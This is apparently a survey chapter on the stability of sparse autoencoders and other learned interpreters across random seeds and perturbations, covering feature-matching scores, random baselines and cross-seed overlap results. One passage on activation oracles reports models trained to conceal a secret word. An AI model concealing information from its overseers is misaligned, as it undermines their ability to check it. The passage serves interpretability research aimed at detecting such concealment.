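# Stability and reproducibility of learned interpreters across seeds and perturbations

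## Learned interpreters and the kinds of change they should withstand

A learned interpreter is a module that researchers train or fit to explain a neural network, called the studied model. The studied model's weights stay frozen, and the interpreter either reads its activations (the vectors of numbers that one layer passes to the next) or queries it for predictions. Researchers use these modules because single neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects, a property known as polysemanticity.

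Training an interpreter involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Suppose a researcher finds that one unit of an interpreter responds to flattery and reports that the studied model represents flattery. If training the interpreter again with a different seed produces no such unit, the report may describe an accident of the first run. A claim about a unit is a claim about the model only if it does not depend on an arbitrary training choice.

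Some of the larger hopes for interpretability depend on this condition. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point to the ambition of listing every feature in a model and checking safety properties against the list, which assumes that one objective list exists. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add more practical reasons. Labelling features takes a great deal of work, and the labels carry over to the next run only if the features do. Also, when a laboratory publishes features but keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot check the features against the data, so recurrence over several runs becomes one of the few signs that a feature reflects a real pattern. Recurrence is only a minimum requirement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*,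 a survey of 138 studies, warn that it does not by itself validate what a feature means.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Let $h$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $z$ with $F$ entries, most of them zero, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

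$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. A feature is one unit of this network. Feature $i$ consists of row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector that detects it, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector that writes it back; the entry $z_i$ gives the strength with which it is active. Papers also use the word latent for a feature. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary, and $F$ is the dictionary size. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

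$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, which some variants drop, penalises dense codes.

Dictionaries are usually several times larger than the activation vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists ratios between 2 and 16 for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Among the largest dictionaries is that of a 16-million-feature SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The loss does not assign meanings to the features, so a person or a language model does this after training by collecting the inputs on which a feature is most active and describing what they have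 in common.

The obvious penalty would be the number of active features, written $L_0$. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, however, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. The main variants get round this in different ways:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the activations, $\lVert z \rVert_1$, to the loss; as a side effect the penalty also shrinks activations that ought to stay large.
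- TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty term.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $B \times k$ largest entries over a batch of $B$ inputs, so that a complex input can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes values below it and passes values above it unchanged; training uses an approximate gradient to penalise $L_0$ directly.
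- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, take an ordinary sparsity rule such as BatchTopK and require in addition that the first $m_1$ features reconstruct the input on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary.

After training, BatchTopK replaces its ranking with a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the features active on an input would depend on the other inputs in its batch, making explanations of that input unstable.

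Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does its job. One is the average number of active features per input, that is, the average $L_0$. The other is reconstruction quality, which papers often express as explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two numbers belong together, because reconstruction tends to get easier as more features are active. In experiments on GPT-2 by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a TopK SAE had an explained variance of 0.862 with 32 active features and 0.892 with 64.

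Good reconstruction and sparsity scores are limited evidence that an SAE is a good interpreter. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure worth studying. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though a common fidelity score was 98.2%. More importantly for reproducibility, two SAEs can have the same explained variance and $L_0$ but describe the same activations with different features.

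### Local surrogates and activation oracles

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method for fitting one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind. To explain why a classifier rates a film review as negative, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and asks the classifier for a prediction on each copy. It then fits a sparse linear model to the answers,

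$$g(x') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x'_j,$$

where $x'_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The words with the largest coefficients $w_j$ are the explanation. LIME never looks at the activations of the studied model, and its surrogate holds only near that one review, so the next review needs a new fit. Since the copies are a random sample, a second fit for the same review can give other coefficients; *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in its own right.

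An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, distinguish two prompts. The studied model reads the target prompt, and the researchers record some of its activation vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The oracle reads the oracle prompt, which contains the number of the layer, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

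$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rest of the oracle then runs as usual and produces an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a chat model), yes-or-no classification questions, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded position. The training changes a small set of weights added to the oracle and does not change the studied model. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which makes repeated runs practical. One of their tests used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

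What counts as agreement depends on the form of the interpreter's output. For an SAE, it means that the sets of vectors are similar, and for LIME, that the lists of coefficients are similar. An oracle answers in sentences, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers make the same claim.

### Four kinds of change

An explanation can change for four reasons related to the interpreter or its input. Testing for three of them involves retraining the interpreter, while testing for the fourth involves querying the same interpreter again.

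| Change | What differs | What stays fixed | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | The random choices of training, above all the initial weights | Studied model, training data, settings | Retrains the interpreter |
| New hyperparameters | Dictionary size, number of active features or SAE variant | Studied model, training data | Retrains the interpreter |
| New training data | The text or images behind the training examples | Studied model, settings, initial weights | Retrains the interpreter |
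| Changed input | The prompt, image or record under explanation | Studied model, interpreter, settings | Queries the same interpreter |

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Of the four kinds of change, it is the most arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, and it allows the cleanest test. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed, and in their largest model only 30% of features recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues sample their training activations at random from a store, which adds a second source of randomness, so they use the same sampling order across runs. Other work uses the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues, for example, discuss initial weights, randomness in the optimiser and the order of the data under one heading.

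Conversely, features can look more reproducible than they are when SAEs share a seed without anyone noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers depended on this.

Dictionary size is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses before training. Changing it changes the shape of the weight matrices, so two SAEs of different sizes cannot start from the same initial weights even if they share a seed number. Any comparison between sizes therefore also includes a seed effect, and the researcher needs to know how much runs of the same size differ across seeds before attributing a difference to size. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that a difference between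 SAE variants is no basis for preferring one if it is smaller than the difference between seeds.

New training data can be a fresh sample from the same corpus or a different corpus. Disagreement between interpreters trained on samples from the same corpus suggests an effect of chance in the sampling. Disagreement across corpora is harder to interpret, since a dictionary trained on legal documents may lack features for poetry only because the relevant activations were absent from its training data.

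The changed-input test varies the input rather than the training. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) change an input so slightly that the studied model's prediction barely changes, then check whether the explanation also barely changes. They measure the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. The prediction must stay nearly constant because an explanation that changes with the model's behaviour may be correct. With an SAE, the test might replace one word of a prompt and compare the active features. An oracle has two inputs to vary, the target prompt and the wording of the question. With LIME, this test overlaps with the seed test because LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. Part of the difference between the explanations of two similar inputs can therefore come from random sampling, unless the researcher fixes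 the sampling seed or draws enough copies to make the effect of sampling negligible.

Retraining the studied model is a different experiment, which tests whether two networks learn the same representations. A disagreement could then come from the networks rather than the interpreter.

### Why the order of features does not matter

Even when two training runs find exactly the same features, their weight matrices can look unrelated. A small TopK SAE shows why. Let the activations have two entries and the dictionary three features, with decoder vectors

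$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1), \qquad c = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Suppose the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, the biases are zero and $k = 1$. For the input $h = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes 3 for $a$, 4 for $b$ and $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5$ for $c$. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns $5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which reconstructs $h$ exactly.

A second SAE can store the same features in the order $c, a, b$. Its encoder computes 5, 3 and 4, TopK again keeps the 5, and the output is again $(3, 4)$. The two SAEs also agree on every other input, so they compute the same function and differ only in the order of their features. However, comparing them position by position pairs $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $a$ and $c$ with $b$. The cosine similarities of these pairs (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which average only 0.47 even though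 the two dictionaries contain the same features.

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ by $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ turns $z$ into $Pz$ and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. This is the permutation symmetry of SAEs. A dictionary of $F$ features has $F!$ possible orders, so three features have 6. In a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds must be reordered in the same way as the features. Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception. Reordering still leaves the full reconstruction unchanged, but moving a feature from an early block to a later one changes the training loss, so the order carries some information.

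ReLU SAEs have a second symmetry. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder vector by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Standard training removes this freedom by holding every decoder vector at length 1. Barez and colleagues explain that this constraint also prevents an SAE from lowering its L1 penalty by making activations small and decoder vectors long, with no gain in sparsity. Song and colleagues accordingly count two dictionaries as equivalent if they agree up to reordering and rescaling.

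Each LIME coefficient belongs to a named word or image region, so researchers can compare it with its counterpart from another fit. The features of an SAE have no names when training ends, so a researcher comparing two dictionaries must first decide which features in one correspond to which in the other.

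## How two feature dictionaries are compared

To compare two SAEs, researchers usually rescale all decoder vectors to length 1, compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other, pair features by some rule, and summarize the pairs' similarities in one number. Two dictionaries that differ only in the length or order of their vectors therefore get a perfect score.

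### Two matching rules

Let $a_1, \dots, a_F$ be the decoder vectors of one SAE and $b_1, \dots, b_F$ those of another, all of length 1. The cosine matrix has the entries

$$C_{ij} = a_i^{\top} b_j,$$

so row $i$ lists the similarity of feature $i$ to every candidate partner. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, the matrix has about 268 million entries.

One rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour, the candidate with the highest cosine in its row. Averaging these row maxima gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

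$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j C_{ij}.$$

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this score to the first public report on SAEs for interpretability (2022), which used it partly to compare dictionaries of different sizes. The score's drawback is that several features can have the same nearest neighbour.

The other rule gives every feature a partner of its own. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that maximises the total similarity,

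$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} C_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this permutation without trying all $F!$ of them, but its running time grows with the cube of $F$. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

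A small example shows how far the two rules can differ. Take two dictionaries of two features each, with the cosine matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, so the mean maximum is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. A one-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once. The diagonal pairs sum to 1.2 and the crossed pairs to 1.0, so the best matching has a mean of 0.60. This mean is lower because $b_2$ has no good counterpart, which the row maxima don't reflect. The column maxima, 0.9 and 0.3, do reflect this and also average 0.60. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, therefore average the scores from the two directions.

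One-to-one matching is also flawed, because maximising total similarity can separate the two most similar features. If the rows of the similarity matrix were (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1), it would choose the two pairs with similarity 0.8, which total 1.6, over the pairs with similarities 0.9 and 0.1, which total 1.0.

On real SAEs, the choice of rule has made little difference so far. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched under the two rules had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours; the exceptions were features whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. This agreement depends on the dictionaries having few near-duplicate features, so it helps to count them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this by setting aside unused features and grouping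 the rest by decoder similarity. It uses four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 because the count depends heavily on the threshold.

### Scores for dictionaries and for single features

PW-MCC, short for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching, with absolute values:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \lvert C_{i,\pi(i)} \rvert.$$

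Song and colleagues take the absolute value because their definition of equivalent dictionaries allows a feature to change sign. This can inflate PW-MCC for SAEs whose activations cannot be negative, because two features with opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions but can still count as a perfect match.

Song and colleagues tested whether PW-MCC reflects how well SAEs recover the features that generated the data. They made synthetic data, with each sample combining three of 16 known features, and trained SAEs with 16 features on it using five seeds. PW-MCC tracked similarity to the true dictionary throughout training. When the SAE had 160 features and the data only 80, however, similarity to the true dictionary was 0.95 but PW-MCC was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the surplus features, which let different runs settle on different good matches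 for the same true feature. The scoring probably contributes too, because the comparison with the true dictionary covers only the best 80 pairs, while PW-MCC averages over all 160.

The shared-feature rule of Paulo and Belrose is stricter. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which gives two permutations $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. Feature $i$ is shared if

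$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7,$$

where $d$ and $e$ are decoder and encoder vectors and the prime marks the second SAE. The score is the fraction of features that are shared. The first condition does some of the work by itself: where the two matchings agreed on a partner, the average similarity was 0.72, and where they disagreed, it was 0.33.

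These scores can give very different impressions of the same SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with three seeds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and computed several scores. The SAEs in the two rows below differ only in whether training included an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights.

| Training | Mean maximum cosine | Best decoder cosine above 0.7 | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
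| No weight penalty | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| L2 weight penalty | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

Without the penalty, about half of the features have a close decoder match, but almost none pass the stricter test. Whether the penalty appears to help also depends on the score used. One likely reason is that the penalty leaves many features without a function, and these still count in the averages. Jedryszek and Crook call a feature alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. With the penalty, 22.5% of alive features are shared. A published overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule and which features were counted.

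All the scores so far describe a pair of dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. They train one anchor SAE and $N$ others with different seeds, then count how many of the others contain a feature with a cosine of at least $\theta$ to the anchor feature $a_i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta\right\}.$$

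The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is normally 0.7. A feature is stable if $\hat{p}_i \ge 0.95$ and unstable if $\hat{p}_i \le 0.05$. A precise estimate of $\hat{p}_i$ requires many training runs. With $N = 95$, as in the main experiment, the standard error is at most about 0.05. With eight comparison runs, the estimate moves in steps of 0.125, so a feature must reappear in all eight to qualify as stable.

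### The random-dictionary baseline

Even two dictionaries of random directions have a mean maximum cosine well above zero. The cosine of two random vectors with $d$ entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. Matching, however, picks the best of $F$ candidates. The probability that one random cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$ candidates lie above $t$. That number falls to one at

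$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}},$$

which is the leading-order estimate of the best cosine that chance produces. For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$ it is about 0.16. This is a slight overestimate, and including the next terms gives about 0.14. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived a more exact baseline from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and its predictions were within 0.03% of measured values for $d$ between 128 and 1,024.

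The random baseline is much higher in narrow models. In a small transformer with $d = 128$, Liu measured a final mean maximum of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline was about 0.30. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. That score would be more than twice the random baseline at $d = 768$ but barely above it in Liu's small transformer.

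Dividing by the baseline does not make scores comparable across models of different widths. Liu reports similarity 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline for Pythia-410M, a language model with $d = 1{,}024$. For the dictionary sizes in that experiment, the formula gives a baseline of no more than about 0.13, so the similarity was at most about 0.6. The small transformer had a higher similarity but a lower multiple of its baseline.

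Each score also needs its own baseline. For random dictionaries, one-to-one matching gives slightly lower values than nearest neighbours, because each feature can be matched only once, and using absolute cosines gives slightly higher values. Scores with a threshold of 0.7 have a baseline of practically zero in wide models, since at $d = 768$ a cosine of 0.7 between random vectors is about 19 standard deviations from the mean.

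*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares every stability score with a random baseline specific to that score. It adds controls based on one-to-one assignment, activation similarity, overlap in the inputs on which features fire, causal effects, streamed data, and synthetic data with known features. It also treats comparisons between seeds as statistically dependent, because nine SAEs form 36 pairs and each SAE belongs to eight of them.

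The main finding is that when training used limited compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may have a dictionary whose directions are hardly more reproducible than random ones.

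An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well with nearly random directions because it also chooses which directions to use for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) isolates this effect on AlphaEarth, a set of vectors that describe places on Earth. An SAE with 1,024 frozen random decoder vectors, 16 of them active per input, explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components. Training the decoder as well raised the figure to 97.3%. On a second data set, Tessera, the frozen version explained only 54%, so the size of the effect depends on the data. SAEs with frozen random parts can also do nearly as well as trained ones on common tests of usefulness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they trail by only 3–8% when a classifier predicts a property of the text from five features.

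Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. They are spread evenly, but activations often have a large mean, and vectors that share this offset have a high cosine similarity even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from one layer of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. In the vision model DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero. Dictionaries whose vectors stay near the mean therefore look alike unless the researcher centres the activations first.

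As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The fraction of stable features collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. High stability in the real GPT-2 thus reflects something the model learned, which a plausible feature description is not enough to establish.

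### The threshold, the vectors and the average

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so roughly half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. That is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. The threshold is easiest to defend when few pairs have similarities near it, and Paulo and Belrose found that matched features fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced the stable fraction and increased the unstable fraction. The ranking of SAE variants by stability stayed the same, so comparisons between variants are more reliable than any single percentage.

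Most scores use only decoder vectors, which describe what a feature writes but not when it is active. These scores can also miss matches for purely geometric reasons. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs whose decoder vectors have only a few non-zero entries. If $s$ of $m$ entries are non-zero, a decoder vector's cosine with a vector spread evenly over all $m$ entries cannot exceed $\sqrt{s/m}$. With 32 of 512 entries the limit is 0.25, so the pair would fail a threshold of 0.7 even if both features detected the same thing. The paper therefore also compares features by the Jaccard index of their activations, which is the number of inputs on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

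An average over a dictionary does not show which features recur. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near that value. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were also rarer, active on an average of 0.18% of tokens (the words or word pieces that a model reads), compared with 0.44% for stable features. Paulo and Belrose found a more complicated relationship with frequency. The rarest features had no counterparts and the most frequent had counterparts in every run, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than those that all runs shared. A high average is therefore little assurance to a researcher interested in one rare feature, such as one that responds to deception. The distribution of scores is more useful, and the reappearance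 probability of that particular feature is better still.

### Similar vectors and similar effects

Matching by activations avoids the geometric problem but requires data. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each feature by the 500 activation vectors on which it is strongest. It then compares two features by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. The experiments match features between layers rather than seeds, but the distance can be computed the same way for SAEs that differ only in seed. They also exclude features with fewer than 30 activations in the sample, so a measure of this kind can miss the rarest features.

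A more demanding test is whether matched features have the same effect on the studied model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed single features from two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment covered three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each. Li sampled 128 features from every SAE and matched each to a partner in the other four by decoder cosine, which gives 2,560 pairs per combination. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activations and running the remaining layers. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in the output and $\delta'$ the change from removing the partner instead, the error is

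$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$.

The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% and 70% in the three combinations. In the controls, no pair passed with an SAE whose decoder stayed random or with shuffled partners, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed with SAEs trained on artificial activations of the same covariance. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above the 0.7 threshold, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs above that threshold passed.

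The reason becomes clear from the error at the layer where the features act, before any later layer runs. Li shows that it equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. For given $c$ and $\rho$ the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. To reach 0.25, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore misses the tolerance at that layer even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. The opposite case fails too. Li made copies of SAEs with the same decoder vectors but with the encoder vectors moved to other features, so that $c = 1$ while the activations differed. None of the 640 pairs passed.

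A rule based on this formula mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 outcomes per combination, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. Li devised the formula-based rule after seeing the first results, but it also made fewer errors on a second sample of features. In one pair, the error grew from 0.178 at the layer to 0.451 at the output, so later layers can enlarge a small difference. The pass rates may not carry over to language models. The combination with the lowest rate used SAEs with 552 active features per token, far more than the 32 or 64 typical of TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

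For language models, Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous submission under review at the journal TMLR. It compares matching features by cosine similarity with matching them by optimal transport, and evaluates the matches by what happens when researchers remove a feature or replace it with its match.

### Shared initial weights

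Agreement between two trained SAEs is evidence of a common result only if they started from different weights. SAEs that start from the same weights agree perfectly before training, so features that change little will still match at the end. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards each other.

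Their example is the archetypal SAE, a method that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for more stable dictionaries. Each decoder vector is a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. The clustering gives the same centres in every run, so all runs start with the same decoder. Fel and colleagues varied the data order and the initial encoder weights but not the initial decoder. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from random decoders.

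When Brzozowski and Chung repeated the procedure on Pythia-160M, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries with a shared starting point, $1 - \text{MMCS}$, stayed at zero throughout training. With random starting points, it fell only to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In the single layer they tested, the reported stability therefore came from the shared start rather than the archetypal constraint.

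The same problem can arise unintentionally. Paulo and Belrose report that the Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, so two of them with the same shape may have had identical initial weights, even if they belong to different layers. A match may be left over from initialisation if the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. The order of features is arbitrary across independent runs, so a feature's partner would have the same index with a probability of only $1/F$.

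Other parts of training can create temporary agreement. Liu tested resampling, a technique that gives new weights to features that have stopped activating. The mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 (the tenth pass over the data), then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Comparing the dictionaries only at epoch 10 would have suggested that resampling made them more reproducible.

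## How many features change when only the random seed changes

Early evidence suggested that changing the seed has little effect on which features an SAE learns. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2's residual stream and found that two SAEs with different seeds learned similar features.

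Even then, the result depended on the training objective. Braun and colleagues also trained end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities when the SAE's output replaces the activations, but not to reconstruct the activations. These SAEs learned quite different features with different seeds. When the objective also included the activations of later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

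### Overlap between two runs and across many

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported much lower overlap for TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every seed. They found that 42% of features were shared, meaning that both their encoder and decoder vectors had a close match in the other run. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Their ICLR 2026 version has the same figures.

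They say the overlap in earlier GPT-2 work was more than 90% and point out that this work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Dictionary size is a weak explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, because their dictionary had 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which were active on a sample of 500,000 tokens. The activation function is a more likely explanation.

The instability is concentrated in particular features rather than spread evenly across them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each other run, about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would have no match in any of the other eight. The actual share was about 35%. This unmatched share fell slowly with each additional run. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that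 some features would remain unmatched however many runs were added, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

Some features without a counterpart have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description identified with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside words, often in other languages. A researcher who had trained only the SAE from that other run would probably have missed the legal feature.

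Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same concentration more precisely with 96 TopK SAEs. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens of GPT-2's layer 7 activations. Of these features, 52.2% were stable, reappearing in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and 9.8% were unstable, reappearing in at most 4. The remaining 38% were spread between these two groups. The overall mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, which implies a mean near 0.6 for that 38%.

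That overall mean is also the expected share of features that have a match in one other run, so it can be compared with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose. It is much higher, and one likely reason is that Gerasimov and colleagues require a match only between decoder vectors. Their dictionaries also had half as many features and came from a different model. Song and colleagues found a similar figure with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where 83% of the matched decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. Roughly four in five features recur under a lenient rule based on decoder vectors, and fewer than half recur in the one experiment with a strict rule and a larger dictionary.

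### Differences between models and layers

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on several layers of three models. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 16,384 features, with the percentages in the same order as the layers.

| Studied model | Layers | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, 7, 10 | 21.9%, 8.0%, 3.1% | 33.9%, 44.7%, 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4, 7, 10 | 13.6%, 6.2%, 6.4% | 42.1%, 51.3%, 46.1% |
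| Gemma 2 2B | 7, 12, 18 | 4.2%, 1.3%, 0.5% | 65.3%, 56.3%, 68.1% |

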